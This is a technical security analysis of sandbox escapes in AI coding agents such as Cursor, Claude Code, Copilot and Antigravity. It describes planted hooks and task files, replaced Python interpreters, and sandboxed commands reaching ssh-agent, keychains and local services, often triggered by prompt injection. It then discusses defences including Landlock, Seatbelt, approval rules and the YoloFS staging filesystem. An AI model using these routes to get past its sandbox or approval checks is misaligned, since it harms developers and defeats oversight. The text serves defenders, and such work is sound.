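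In the second case, the agent writes the settings file, which the kernel allows because the file is in the workspace. When the agent finishes its turn, Cursor checks for end-of-turn hooks, finds the new one, and runs its command with the user's permissions. The sandbox on the agent's shell commands does not apply because Cursor itself started this command. The hook stays in place, so it can run again after later turns.

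GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. NVD had not added its own score when it last changed the record in June 2026. GitHub assumed a simple attack that needs no existing privileges and only passive involvement by the user. The published score for Cursor's earlier git-hook flaw was based on a much harder attack.

How quickly a planted hook runs depends on when the product loads its hook files. Plaskett, who reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in May 2026, wrote that the implementations he examined load hooks only at startup, so a planted hook would act as a backdoor in the next session. But according to Cursor's current documentation, the editor watches its hook files and reloads them automatically. Defenders should assume automatic reloading, where a hook written during a turn might run at the end of that turn without a restart.

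Using `.claude/settings.local.json` makes the change harder to notice. Cursor's *Third Party Hooks* describes it as a git-ignored file for personal overrides. If the project does ignore it, the file won't appear in git's ordinary list of changes, where most developers check what an agent has done.

### How compatibility adds files to protect

Cursor reads Claude Code's hook files and translates the names of events and tools, so a team can reuse hooks written for Claude Code. But this also lets a file that isn't part of Cursor's own design start programs in Cursor. Whoever lists the files that Cursor's sandbox should protect therefore has to know every foreign format that other parts of Cursor accept.

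Visual Studio Code (VS Code) introduced agent hooks as a preview feature, using the same format as Claude Code and Copilot CLI, according to its release notes, *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). GitHub Copilot in VS Code now reads hooks from several places in a project, according to Visual Studio Code's documentation on hooks.

| Product | Its own hook files in the project | Claude Code's two project settings files |
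|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` | These are its own files |
| Cursor | `.cursor/hooks.json` | Reads both by default |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | JSON files in `.github/hooks`, and two settings files in `.github/copilot` | Reads both |

Cursor and Copilot combine hooks from different files, so a hook in one file does not replace a hook for the same event in another. A planted hook can therefore run alongside the team's legitimate hooks, which keep working.

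Cursor's sandbox now write-protects JSON files in `.claude` as well as in `.cursor`. NVD lists only the version that fixed the flaw, so it is unclear whether this protection was the whole fix. Cursor still loads Claude Code's hooks by default, but a team that has none can turn off third-party configuration imports. In VS Code, an older editor setting that disabled hooks doesn't stop the current Copilot runtime from loading them.

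The table suggests a further problem for people who use two products on the same project. Cursor's published list of protected paths doesn't include Copilot's hook files in `.github`. This makes sense if only Cursor is in use, because Cursor does not run those files. But a developer who lets Cursor's agent edit a project and later opens it with Copilot should check whether anything else prevents Cursor's agent from writing Copilot hooks. A sandbox's maker can protect the files its own product reads, but probably can't keep track of the files read by every other tool a customer has installed.

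VS Code's task files have spread between products in the same way. Zed reads them, and so does Eclipse Theia, a framework for building editors. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Theia/Task package* records that Theia before version 1.69.0 could run tasks from a project without requiring workspace trust. If the project's settings also disabled confirmation for AI tools, sending a chat message could be enough to trigger the task. By then, VS Code had for years required workspace trust before running a project's tasks.

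### The Antigravity task and Google's ruling

Google's Antigravity also acts on VS Code task files. Cohen and colleagues found that its agent could write one and that the host later ran the task automatically. They called the finding "A time bomb in .vscode", presumably because the harmful command runs after a delay.

The attack bypassed Secure Mode, the highest security setting for Antigravity's agents. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, Secure Mode runs all the agent's commands in a sandbox and limits their network access. These limits don't stop the command in the task file, because it doesn't run as one of the agent's commands.

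Google ruled the finding valid but hard to exploit and placed it in the category "Other valid security vulnerabilities", with the note "sandbox bypass". Google also praised the report's quality, so it does not seem to dispute that the attack works, only how likely it is.

Google's position has some merit, because the attack requires a developer who trusts the repository and also depends on the model following the hidden instructions and the editor running the task before anyone notices the new file. Any of these steps can fail, and models do refuse some injected instructions.

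According to The Next Web, Pillar responds that "hard to exploit" is too broad a label, since trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk of using these tools. The Jamf attacks support Pillar on this point. Real attackers had already persuaded developers to open and trust hostile repositories, even though those attacks needed a visible malicious task file. An attack through Antigravity's agent would need only text. However, the Jamf attacks did not depend on a model's behaviour, so they don't show how often a model would follow such text.

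Google's response to an earlier Pillar finding also weakens the argument from difficulty. That flaw let an attacker insert commands into Antigravity's file search. According to SecurityWeek, it too bypassed Secure Mode, and an attacker could trigger it through prompt injection. Google patched it in late February 2026, so it evidently did not consider the flaw too unlikely to fix just because an attack required a successful prompt injection. Google may have treated the two flaws differently because it could fix the earlier one by adding a missing check on a tool's input, which took nothing away from users. Restricting task files would affect developers who want an agent to set up their build commands.

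There is no sign that Google has fixed the flaw since July. On 4 September 2026, Pillar's status table still showed only the ruling, although it listed fixes for findings in other vendors' products. Teams that use Antigravity should assume the route is still open. After an agent has worked on a project, they can inspect `.vscode` with a program that doesn't run tasks before reopening the folder in the editor. Google could close the route by making task files read-only for the agent, or by asking the developer before the editor runs a task that has changed since it last ran.

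### When agents changed their own settings

Both cases have precedents from 2025, when agents could edit the settings that were supposed to limit them. In CVE-2025-53773, injected text could lead GitHub Copilot to change the project's VS Code settings so that it could run commands without asking for approval. In CVE-2025-54135, Cursor asked for approval before its agent changed an existing sensitive file but not before it created a new one, so the agent could add a missing tool-server configuration and Cursor would start the program named there. The vendors fixed both flaws that summer. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code gives the model tools for editing files and running shell commands, and that attackers are likely to target such tools. The Copilot flaw showed that an editing tool can be as dangerous as a shell tool if it can change the file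 that controls whether shell commands need approval.

Since then, vendors have given configuration files special protection. Plaskett found that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all try to protect their configuration while the agent runs. They check the paths of files that the agent tries to edit and, where a sandbox is on, make particular files in the project read-only. These checks have had faults. Plaskett lists five Cursor advisories about overwriting sensitive files. Two concern unusual ways of writing a path on Windows, and another involves `.code-workspace` files, which hold editor settings but are outside the `.vscode` folder.

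### VS Code's approval rule for sensitive files

VS Code can require approval before an agent saves an edit to a sensitive file, as defined by a list of path patterns. The example in Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* lets the agent edit everything without approval except JSON files in `.vscode` folders and files named `.env`, which often hold passwords. The `.vscode` pattern covers the editor's settings, its tasks and one of the places it looks for tool servers. The example does not cover Copilot's hook files in `.github` or Claude Code's in `.claude`, so a team that copies it should add them.

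Asking before the save matters because Copilot writes its edits to disk before the user reviews them. Other programs can read the changed file while the editor still shows the edits as pending. This is rarely a problem for a source file, but an agent hook or an automatic task might run before the user decides whether to keep it.

The rule has several exceptions. A saved approval for the exact file lets later edits through without a prompt, as does a global setting that approves every tool. The Allow all permission level also skips confirmation. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, sessions that work in a separate worktree, a second set of the project's files, always use that level. Autopilot, a mode in which the agent continues by itself until it considers the task complete, also approves every tool, so the rule is weakest in the sessions that people are least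 likely to watch.

The rule also applies only to supported editing tools. An agent can change the same file with a shell command, and VS Code has a separate check for commands that write files. By default, that check requires approval only when it detects a write outside the workspace, so writing to `.vscode`, which is inside, doesn't trigger it. Microsoft says its detection of file writes is limited and calls automatic approval of terminal commands a convenience, not a security boundary. For shell commands, it recommends the agent sandbox, which is in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

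| How the configuration gets into the project | Workspace trust | Approval for sensitive edits | Read-only path in the command sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives with the repository | Holds it back until the user trusts the folder | No effect | No effect |
| The agent's editing tool writes it later | No effect, because the folder is already trusted | Asks the user, unless an exception applies | No effect if the tool runs outside the sandbox |
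| A shell command writes it later | No effect, because the folder is already trusted | No effect | Refuses the write |

A product needs all three controls, and the approval rule and the sandbox should cover the same list of files. If the approval rule covers a hook file that the sandbox leaves writable, an agent could use a shell command to make an edit the user has just refused.

Deciding how long to make that list is harder. Snowflake's *Permission modes* says its coding agent's default rules require approval for VS Code's JSON files, everything in `.git`, and `.code-workspace` files. The rules also cover files that control how a project is built, such as `package.json`, where JavaScript projects list the libraries they use. An agent has to edit that file whenever it adds a library, so the user will see the prompt during ordinary work and may soon approve it out of habit. Leaving it off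 the list would avoid those prompts, but build files can start programs too.

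## Virtual environments, build scripts and tests

Developers ask coding agents to repair builds, add libraries and write tests, and all this work produces files that someone will later run. A Makefile lists the commands that build a program. A package file can name scripts that run when a developer installs the project's libraries. A test file is a program. A virtual environment is a project folder with its own Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) and its own libraries, so two projects on one machine can use different versions.

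Docker's *Workspace trust* documentation warns that build scripts run code during ordinary development. It tells users to review an agent's changes before running them, as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This works for a Makefile because its commands don't run until the developer starts the build, but a flaw in Cursor showed that it doesn't work for files the editor runs automatically.

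### The interpreter that Cursor's extension ran

Cursor published advisory GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c for a flaw in its editor on macOS. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), a sandboxed agent could replace the interpreter in a virtual environment with a malicious program. Microsoft's Python extension would then run that program outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, so it could change files outside the workspace and launch applications.

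A Python editor has to find a project's interpreters before it can check code or run tests, so the extension searches for them automatically in a step called interpreter discovery. Cohen and colleagues found that Cursor's extension ran the altered interpreter during this search.

| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's shell command replaces the interpreter | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | Waits for the agent |
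| 2 | The Python extension finds the environment and runs the interpreter | The developer's, in full | Nothing |
| 3 | The editor displays the agent's changes | The developer's, in full | Starts the review |

After an agent writes to a build script, the developer still has to run a command to execute it, so a careful developer can read the file first. Discovery needs no such command, so the program may already have run by the time the developer reviews it. Workspace trust does not prevent this, because the user trusted the folder before the agent started work.

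The developer may not notice afterwards either. The security company SentinelOne describes a replacement that still behaves like a normal Python interpreter. The company advises defenders to look for interpreter files that are shell scripts instead of compiled programs or links to them.

GitHub scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10, below the 8.5 it gave Cursor's agent-hook flaw. In its score, GitHub assumed that some condition on the victim's machine has to be met before an attack can work.

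### What the fix changed

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, but neither the NVD record nor Cursor's list of protected paths shows how. The list doesn't include the interpreter or any other part of a virtual environment. Cursor may have changed how the extension searches, or added a sandbox rule that the list omits.

A rule covering only the usual folder names would not have been enough. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that discovery recognises an environment by what a folder contains, whatever its name. Cursor's first git fix failed for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues recommend constraining any automatic discovery that executes programs from the workspace. An editor could do this by asking the developer before running an unfamiliar interpreter, or by running discovery under the same limits as the agent.

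Customers should ask Cursor which approach it took. If the fix only changed discovery, an altered interpreter could remain in the project and would run with full rights the next time the developer started the tests from an ordinary terminal.

It is also unclear which versions contain the fix. Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) dates it to 14 July and says that Cursor shipped it on an older release line. Version 3.11, from the main line, came out on 10 July, so by that account it lacks the fix. NVD lists only versions before 3.1.2 as affected, which would make the higher-numbered 3.11 safe. Cursor publishes no archive of old builds, so outsiders can't settle the question by testing. Cursor's documentation already describes features of version 3.23, so this mainly matters to companies that keep the editor at an older version.

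Those companies may also have missed the warning. The advisory had no CVE number when Backslash Security wrote about it on 29 July, so teams that track only CVEs would not have seen it. NVD published its record on 11 August.

### Where path rules stop working

Path rules work well for files that have a fixed location and role and that agents rarely need to change, but build files and tests do not fit that description.

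| File | What starts it outside the sandbox | Does ordinary work require the agent to change it? | Can a path rule protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hook or editor task | Git or the editor | Rarely | Yes, if the rule covers every place where the program looks |
| Makefile or package script | The developer's build or install command | Often | Only by preventing some of the work |
| Test file | The developer's test run | In most programming tasks | No, because writing tests is part of the task |
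| Virtual environment | The editor's search, or the developer running Python | Whenever the agent installs a library | Not by folder name |

Cursor's protected paths are all in or close to the first row, and they include no Makefiles, package files or tests. Leaving them out seems right, since an agent that had to ask before every change to a test would not save its user much time.

Virtual environments are the difficult case. The agent needs to run the interpreter and add libraries, but seldom needs to replace the interpreter. A sandbox could in principle allow new libraries and refuse changes to the interpreter and other programs. This would stop the interpreter from being replaced, as it was in Cursor's case, but a library the agent had altered would still run when the developer's program loaded it.

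Broader rules have broken ordinary work. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user of Google's Antigravity reported that its sandbox blocked everything in the project's ignore list, the file that tells git what to leave out. Virtual environments are usually on that list, so the agent couldn't run Python. The user worked around this by disabling the ignore list between commits. *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache*, a report by a Cursor user, describes a similar fault. A rule meant to protect git's files also matched a harmless file in the cache of uv, a Python package manager, and each failure led the agent to ask to run the command outside the sandbox.

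Another option is to keep the real environment outside the workspace. The agent then can't alter the environment's interpreter, but it also can't install libraries there without approval. The agent could still create a second environment inside the workspace, so the editor would also have to stop searching the workspace for environments.

### What a diff leaves out

For files that the agent has to write, the usual remedy is to read the changes before running anything. Docker's documentation recommends doing this with git's diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a project. But the diff omits other files as well as git hooks.

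| What the agent changed | In git's ordinary diff of the project folder | In the commits the agent made |
|---|---|---|
| A Makefile or test that git already tracks | Shown line by line | Shown line by line |
| A new file that nobody has added to git | Not shown, though git's status lists it | Absent until the agent commits it |
| An ignored file, such as an interpreter or an installed library | Not shown | Absent, unless the agent overrode the ignore list |
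| A library added to the project | Its name and version, but not its code | The same |
| A compiled program that git tracks | Only the fact that it changed | The same |

Files that git ignores matter most here because changes to them don't appear in the diff. Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that these files are often sensitive or large. Users normally tell git to ignore both the virtual environment and the folder of installed JavaScript libraries, and both contain code that runs every day. A reviewer could read every line of the diff and approve it without seeing that the project contained an altered interpreter.

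Reviewers can miss malicious code even when the diff is complete. In a test, it can look like ordinary setup, since tests often create files, start programs and contact servers. A short change to a Makefile may call a harmful script elsewhere in the project. Review works best when the changes are small and the reviewer understands the agent's task, and it is much less effective after a long unattended session that touched hundreds of files.

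Approval prompts don't solve this problem. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and counted uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of them. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

### Running builds and tests under the agent's limits

When an agent runs the tests, the command sandbox confines them and the programs they start. The risk arises when the developer runs the same tests from an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. Running them in the sandbox as well would remove much of this risk without requiring the developer to recognise malicious code first.

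Some builds and tests cannot run under those limits, for example because they need the network, a database or a graphics processor. Zhong and colleagues found that a sandbox poorly suited to the work was one cause in 41 of the 290 reports, including reports of blocked test suites and builds. The team also designed 11 tasks around commands that do hidden damage. In each task, Codex ran the command in its sandbox, met a restriction and asked the user to allow the command outside the sandbox. The approval prompt named the command but gave no sign of the damage it would do.

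The sandbox also leaves the workspace writable, so a test running inside the sandbox can still alter the virtual environment that a program outside it later uses. Build caches could provide another path. Cursor has an optional setting that lets sandboxed and unsandboxed commands share the caches of tools such as npm and pip to avoid repeated downloads. If a tool doesn't verify what it takes from the cache, a build outside the sandbox might use code that the agent changed. The setting is off by default, and a team worried about this should probably leave it off.

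Code also leaves the developer's machine, so a colleague's computer that fetches the change, or a server that runs the tests after each upload, needs its own sandbox.

### Working on a separate clone

A separate clone addresses the timing problem because the agent's files don't reach the developer's editor until someone brings them over. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's virtual machines for agents, offer a separate clone as an option, but by default they share the developer's folder. An editor on the developer's machine could then discover an environment that the agent wrote inside the virtual machine.

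Putting the agent on its own git branch is not enough protection. Docker calls its branch option a convenience, not a security boundary, because the agent still has the full repository. If the developer instead uses a true clone and merges only reviewed commits from it, the virtual environment, the hooks and any uncommitted new files stay in the clone.

The developer then has to rebuild the environment from the project's list of libraries, which the agent may have changed. If the agent added a malicious library, that library's install script could run outside the virtual machine during the rebuild. So a reviewer should check the name and source of each new library before installing it. The merge also brings in the Makefile and tests, which are then as dangerous as if the agent had written them in the developer's folder.

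Maintaining two environments also takes more work. Docker lets the agent install packages inside the virtual machine, with administrator rights if needed. But one user reported that installing packages and creating a virtual environment both failed there (*Cannot create Python venv or install packages inside new Docker Sandbox*). Developers who run into this may go back to sharing the folder.

### Staging every change in the filesystem

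YoloFS, an experimental Linux filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, stores all of an agent's changes separately, including those to files that git ignores, and leaves the original files unchanged until the user commits the session. The agent's commands run as they would on a normal disk. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the write to the copy. It also keeps a map of whether the agent should see a changed copy, an original file or nothing at each affected path. Only the user can commit or discard the session.

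For interpreter discovery, this should restore the missing pause. An editor running outside YoloFS would still find the original interpreter, because the replacement exists only in the agent's view. However, the developer can't simply open the agent's work in that editor before committing it.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of changed files, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Staging can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS controls access separately and by default asks the user before a command reads from the home directory.

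Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 11 tasks with hidden damage. The commands did ordinary jobs, such as formatting code or building a package, but also deleted or overwrote project files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. In one of those three, an install script reset the project's configuration and its `.env` file, which Claude judged normal for an installation.

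The results are encouraging for accidents but less informative about attacks. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. More importantly, the agent in these tasks was trying to help its user. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to alter an interpreter has no reason to reverse the change, which leaves the user's review as the only safeguard. Defenders therefore shouldn't count the eight self-corrections as blocked attacks. A design aimed mainly at mistakes is still reasonable, because prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports.

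Inconvenience does not seem to be an obstacle to adopting YoloFS. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with it and 0.9 times without it. The team told the agents to use shell commands in this comparison, so anyone adopting YoloFS should check that the agent's built-in editing tool goes through it too. YoloFS covers only files, so a sandbox still has to limit network access.

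The larger difficulty is how much there is to review. In a performance test based on Linux kernel development, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. YoloFS needed 3.5 extra seconds to apply them, but no person could read them all. A filesystem that records every change shows the reviewer ignored files too, but a planted interpreter could be hard to find among thousands of new library files.

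Most of those files don't need to be kept. A developer can discard the folders that build tools and package managers generated, review the source files, tests and list of libraries, and rebuild the folders from what they reviewed. The rebuild should run in a sandbox, because it will execute install scripts that nobody has read.

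## ssh-agent, keychains and how kernels block local sockets

A local service acts as soon as a sandboxed command sends it a request, whereas a planted hook or test does nothing until another program runs it, which gives the developer some chance of finding it first. The services that hold a developer's keys and passwords matter most, because even if a sandbox hides every key file, a command can still reach a program that has already read those files.

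### How ssh-agent signs for other programs

SSH is a protocol for logging in to other computers, and developers also use it to fetch and publish code through services such as GitHub. The user has a private key, and the server has the matching public key. At login, the user's SSH program uses the private key to sign data about the connection, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The private key is normally stored in a file encrypted with a passphrase.

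ssh-agent saves the user from typing that passphrase at every login. OpenBSD's *SSH-AGENT(1)*, the program's manual, describes it as a program that holds private keys and listens on a Unix socket. Other programs find the socket through environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the one that started it.

| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the kernel checks |
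|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key-loading tool reads the key file and gives the key to ssh-agent | The developer's, in full | May this process read the key file? Yes. |
| 2 | The coding agent's shell command connects to ssh-agent | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process connect to the socket? That depends on the sandbox. |
| 3 | ssh-agent signs the data that the command sent | The developer's, in full | Nothing. The key is already in ssh-agent's memory. |
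| 4 | The shell command presents the signature to a server | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process reach the server? That depends on the network rules. |

According to an older edition of the OpenBSD manual, ssh-agent never sends a private key to a client, but performs private-key operations itself and returns the results. This is good protection against theft, because a command that loses access to the socket can't make any more signatures. But while it has access, the command can log in as the user to any server that accepts one of the loaded keys. A sandbox rule that blocks the key file doesn't prevent this, since the file was only needed in step 1.

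ssh-agent does restrict who may connect, but only by user account. According to the 2016 manual published by DragonFly BSD (2016), the socket is accessible only to the current user, whose account the sandboxed commands normally share.

### Limits on each key

A developer can attach limits to a key when loading it into ssh-agent, such as a lifetime after which ssh-agent deletes the key. This helps if the developer leaves the machine on overnight, but the key is usually loaded while the developer is working, which is when the coding agent is most likely to be running.

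ssh-agent can also ask for confirmation before each use of a key. The dialog identifies the key, but it doesn't identify the program that asked. A developer who has just told a coding agent to publish a change expects a dialog and will probably accept it, even if a different command caused it. This is the same weakness as in other approval prompts, with less information to go on.

Since 2022, OpenSSH has let users restrict a key in ssh-agent to certain destinations. ssh-agent won't sign a login to any other server. A command can still log in to the permitted servers, so the restriction works best for a key that gives access to only one or two servers. ssh-agent uses a restricted key only for logins, so the key can't sign git commits.

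A hardware key keeps the private key on a separate device and can require a touch for each signature. A program can't supply that touch, so this is the strongest of the four limits against a command that runs while nobody is at the desk. But the device doesn't show what it is about to sign. If a malicious request arrives just before an expected one, the user may approve it by mistake, then see the key flash again and assume the first touch failed.

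ssh-agent does not limit a key's lifetime or destinations, or require confirmation before the key is used, unless the user sets those options. Any program that can connect to the agent can therefore repeatedly use any key added without them.

### Keychains and the Secret Service

ssh-agent lets a client use a key without revealing it, but a password store returns the password or access token itself. The client can keep a copy, which works after the connection closes until the user changes the password or revokes the token.

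On macOS, the keychain holds passwords, tokens and certificates. A program requests an item through a system library, which sends a message to a background process called `securityd`. These messages use Mach, the part of the macOS kernel that lets processes communicate, rather than a Unix socket. In the traditional keychain, each item has a list of applications that can read it without prompting the user. If another application requests the item, macOS prompts the user for permission.

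Checking which application makes a request is better than checking only the user account, because it can distinguish a mail program from an unknown script. But the check doesn't depend on who started the application. If an item's list of allowed applications includes a general command-line tool, any process that can run the tool with access to the keychain may be able to use it to get the item. A sandbox can prevent this by blocking messages to `securityd`.

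Blocking those messages also breaks legitimate tools. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* reports that `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, can't read its access token from the keychain inside Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. `gh` doesn't report the failure and sends its request without the token, so GitHub rejects it. The sandbox also blocks access to `trustd`, the system service `gh` uses to check websites' certificates.

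Claude Code has no setting that opens these message services, so Apache Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox, where it can read its own token. Apache Magpie also blocks the workaround of having `gh` print the token and passing it to commands inside the sandbox, which would give every command a copy. The coding agent can still act on GitHub as the user, but only through `gh`. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* adds confirmation prompts for changes that other people can see, but acknowledges that they catch only the common forms of a command.

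Linux desktops commonly use the Secret Service, a shared interface that GNOME Keyring and other password stores implement. Programs send it D-Bus messages to search for an item by its labels and request its secret. Items belong to collections, which the user can lock with a password. If the collection is locked, the service asks the user to unlock it first.

On many desktops, logging in automatically unlocks the main collection. GNOME Keyring then barely distinguishes between the user's programs, so any program that can reach it over D-Bus can request any unlocked password. Locking the collection protects its passwords, but few people keep it locked while they work.

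A sandbox can leave out the D-Bus socket entirely. If a command needs D-Bus for something else, such as showing a notification, the sandbox can route its messages through a proxy that passes on only those for permitted services, as the Linux application system Flatpak does. An unfiltered socket could expose systemd as well as the passwords.

### Other services that act for a command

gpg-agent does for GnuPG, a program that signs and encrypts files, roughly what ssh-agent does for SSH. It signs and also decrypts, so a command that reaches it may be able to sign a software release as the user or read a file that someone encrypted for the user. gpg-agent can hold SSH keys as well, in which case it lends the authority to log in too. It remembers a passphrase for a while after the user types it, so a later request may not cause a prompt.

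Sandboxed commands can use application launchers to start programs outside the sandbox. On macOS, programs can open and control each other with messages called Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them lets a sandboxed command launch other applications unsandboxed, without asking the user. macOS still asks the user before the command can control an application that is already running. A similar route exists in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. When a Linux command starts a Windows program, WSL passes the request to Windows over a Unix socket, so a sandboxed command can start Windows programs only if it can use Unix sockets.

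Databases, debuggers and development servers often listen on localhost, the network address a computer uses for itself. Many don't require a password, because their creators assumed that only the developer could connect. A debugger usually lets its client run code in the program being debugged, so a sandboxed command that reaches an unprotected debugger can run code outside the sandbox. An unprotected database may expose only its data, but that can still be harmful.

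Developers usually open localhost for test suites, many of which start a small server and connect to it. To fix failing tests, Apache Magpie recommends allowing commands to listen on local ports and adding localhost to the permitted network addresses. It correctly argues that this doesn't let commands reach anything outside the machine, but it leaves out the services already running on the machine. On macOS, the permission to listen also lets commands connect to every port on localhost, according to Anthropic's documentation. Adding localhost to the permitted addresses opens every local port to commands that use the sandbox's proxy.

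The problem is smaller on Linux because Claude Code gives each command a private localhost. A test can start a server and connect to it there without a sandbox exception, and a command can't connect directly to the developer's database. Following the macOS advice on Linux would help such tests little and would still open the local ports through the proxy.

### What the kernel can see

A process connects to a service such as ssh-agent with two system calls. The first creates a socket of a given type, such as Unix or internet. The second connects that socket to an address, which for most Unix sockets is a file path. Methods of blocking the connection differ mainly in which of these calls they can examine and how much of each call they can read.

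On macOS, Seatbelt can check a socket's path when a process tries to connect to it, so a sandbox can allow ssh-agent's socket and refuse all others. Seatbelt controls connecting to a socket separately from reading the socket file's metadata, so a command may be able to see that a socket exists without being able to connect to it.

On Linux, seccomp can't block a Unix socket by its path because it can check only the numbers a program passes in a system call. The call that creates a socket includes a number for the socket's type. The call that connects it passes the memory address of the path, and seccomp can't read what is stored there. Even if it could, another thread of the program might change the path between the check and the connection. A seccomp filter that has to keep commands away from ssh-agent therefore stops them from creating Unix sockets at all.

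This filter also blocks harmless uses. A test that starts its own server on a Unix socket will fail, even though it involves nothing outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can still reach Claude Code's network proxy because a separate relay program carries their traffic there.

Linux can also hide the socket. According to Apache Magpie, any path Bubblewrap leaves out of a command's view of the filesystem doesn't exist for that command, so the command gets a "no such file" error rather than Seatbelt's "operation not permitted". Without the socket's file, the command has no path to connect to.

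Making a socket's folder read-only does not stop programs from connecting to the socket. A read-only mount prevents changes to stored files, and connecting to a socket doesn't change one. A sandbox that gives a command read-only access to the whole disk can therefore protect all the developer's files from changes but leave every local service with a socket on the disk reachable. By default, Claude Code lets commands read most of the machine, so on Linux it relies largely on the seccomp filter to block these services. Anthropic lists the filter as an optional component, so defenders should check that it is installed.

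Turning off the network does not block these sockets either. A network namespace gives a process its own network connections, including its own localhost, and isolates abstract sockets, a Linux type of Unix socket that has a name but no file. It does not isolate sockets that have a path, so a command with no network access can still reach ssh-agent if the socket is visible in its filesystem.

| Method | Unix socket with a path | Abstract Unix socket | Port on localhost |
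|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Can allow or refuse each path | Does not exist on macOS | Can restrict connections |
| Seccomp | Can only refuse all Unix sockets | Can only refuse all Unix sockets | Can only refuse internet sockets as a class |
| Read-only mount | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Leaving the file out of the view | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Network namespace | No effect | Blocks those outside | Blocks direct connections to the host |
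| Landlock, on a recent kernel | Can allow or refuse by path | Blocks those created outside the sandbox | Can allow or refuse by port number |

### Landlock's new rule for sockets

Landlock could not restrict connections to sockets with a path until 2026. Salaün lists abstract sockets as covered since version 6 of Landlock's programming interface and sockets with a path since version 9. The newer rule is based on paths, so a sandbox can make an exception for one service, much as Seatbelt already could on macOS. Landlock allows no exceptions for abstract sockets.

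The rule applies only to connections that leave the sandbox, so a command can still reach a server that it or another process in the same sandbox started. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that such connections "should be expected and harmless". A test that uses its own Unix socket would run normally under this rule, but a seccomp filter would break it.

Many machines don't have the rule yet. In *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, Salaün (2026) asked in April for the rule to be included in Linux 7.1, and the kernel documentation for that version covers it. Linux 7.1 came out on 14 June 2026. It is not a long-term support release, and its changes will reach many distributions over the following months, according to Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.1 Officially Released with New NTFS Driver, Intel FRED* (2026). Companies that stay on long-term kernels may wait longer.

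A sandbox that uses Landlock also has to work on older kernels. Salaün recommends checking which Landlock version the kernel supports and applying whatever limits are available. This is sensible for most programs, since partial protection is better than none, but the same coding agent with the same settings could block access to ssh-agent on one laptop and allow it on another, without showing an error. A vendor that relies on the new rule should warn the user when the kernel lacks it, or use a seccomp filter on those kernels.

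Landlock's rules for network ports are less precise. They have covered TCP since version 4 and UDP since version 10, but each rule specifies a port number and not a host. If a sandbox allows a database's port so that commands can reach a remote test server, the rule also allows connections to that port on localhost.

Landlock prevents one kind of confused deputy attack. If a restricted process opens a file and passes the open file to a service, Landlock's limits on that open file still apply, even if the service is unrestricted. But most requests to a local service contain only a file name or data to sign, so this protection doesn't apply to them.

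### When signed commits stopped working

Apache Magpie, a framework for projects that use coding agents, includes a strict configuration for Claude Code. The configuration is meant to withstand attacks such as an instruction hidden in a security report sent to the project. Under it, commands that Claude Code runs can't read most of the home directory, including the usual folder for SSH keys.

This configuration broke signed commits. Developers sign git commits so that others can check whose key signed them. With SSH keys, git starts a signing program, which reads the public key and has ssh-agent sign the commit with the matching private key. Inside the sandbox, the signing program had the environment variable with the location of ssh-agent's socket but couldn't connect to the socket.

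The error messages made the cause hard to recognise. On macOS, the signing program reported that there was no private key for the public key it had found. In other cases, the error was that ssh-agent had refused or that the server had denied permission. Someone who takes these errors literally might replace a working key, or turn off the sandbox after everything else has failed.

The fix depends on the operating system.

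| | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| What refuses the request | Seatbelt, when the signing program tries to connect | Seccomp, when the program tries to create a Unix socket |
| Effect of making the socket readable | The program can see the socket but can't connect | The program still can't connect |
| What makes signing work | Permission to read and connect to that socket | Permission to use Unix sockets in general |
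| Other services this exposes | None, if the permission covers only that socket | Any whose socket is visible in the sandbox |

Apache Magpie tested whether file permissions could fix commit signing on Linux. It made the folders that gpg-agent uses readable and writable, but a signed commit still failed. It then had a program create two sockets. The kernel allowed the internet socket but refused the Unix socket, which showed that the path did not cause the failure.

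On macOS, the path to the system's ssh-agent socket includes an identifier that changes, so the permission has to use a pattern instead of a fixed path. Apache Magpie warns against allowing the whole temporary directory instead, because other programs also keep credentials there. On Linux, it advises allowing Unix sockets only together with rules that hide the sockets commands shouldn't use. Those rules replace the protection the seccomp filter provided, and somebody has to update them whenever a new service appears on the machine.

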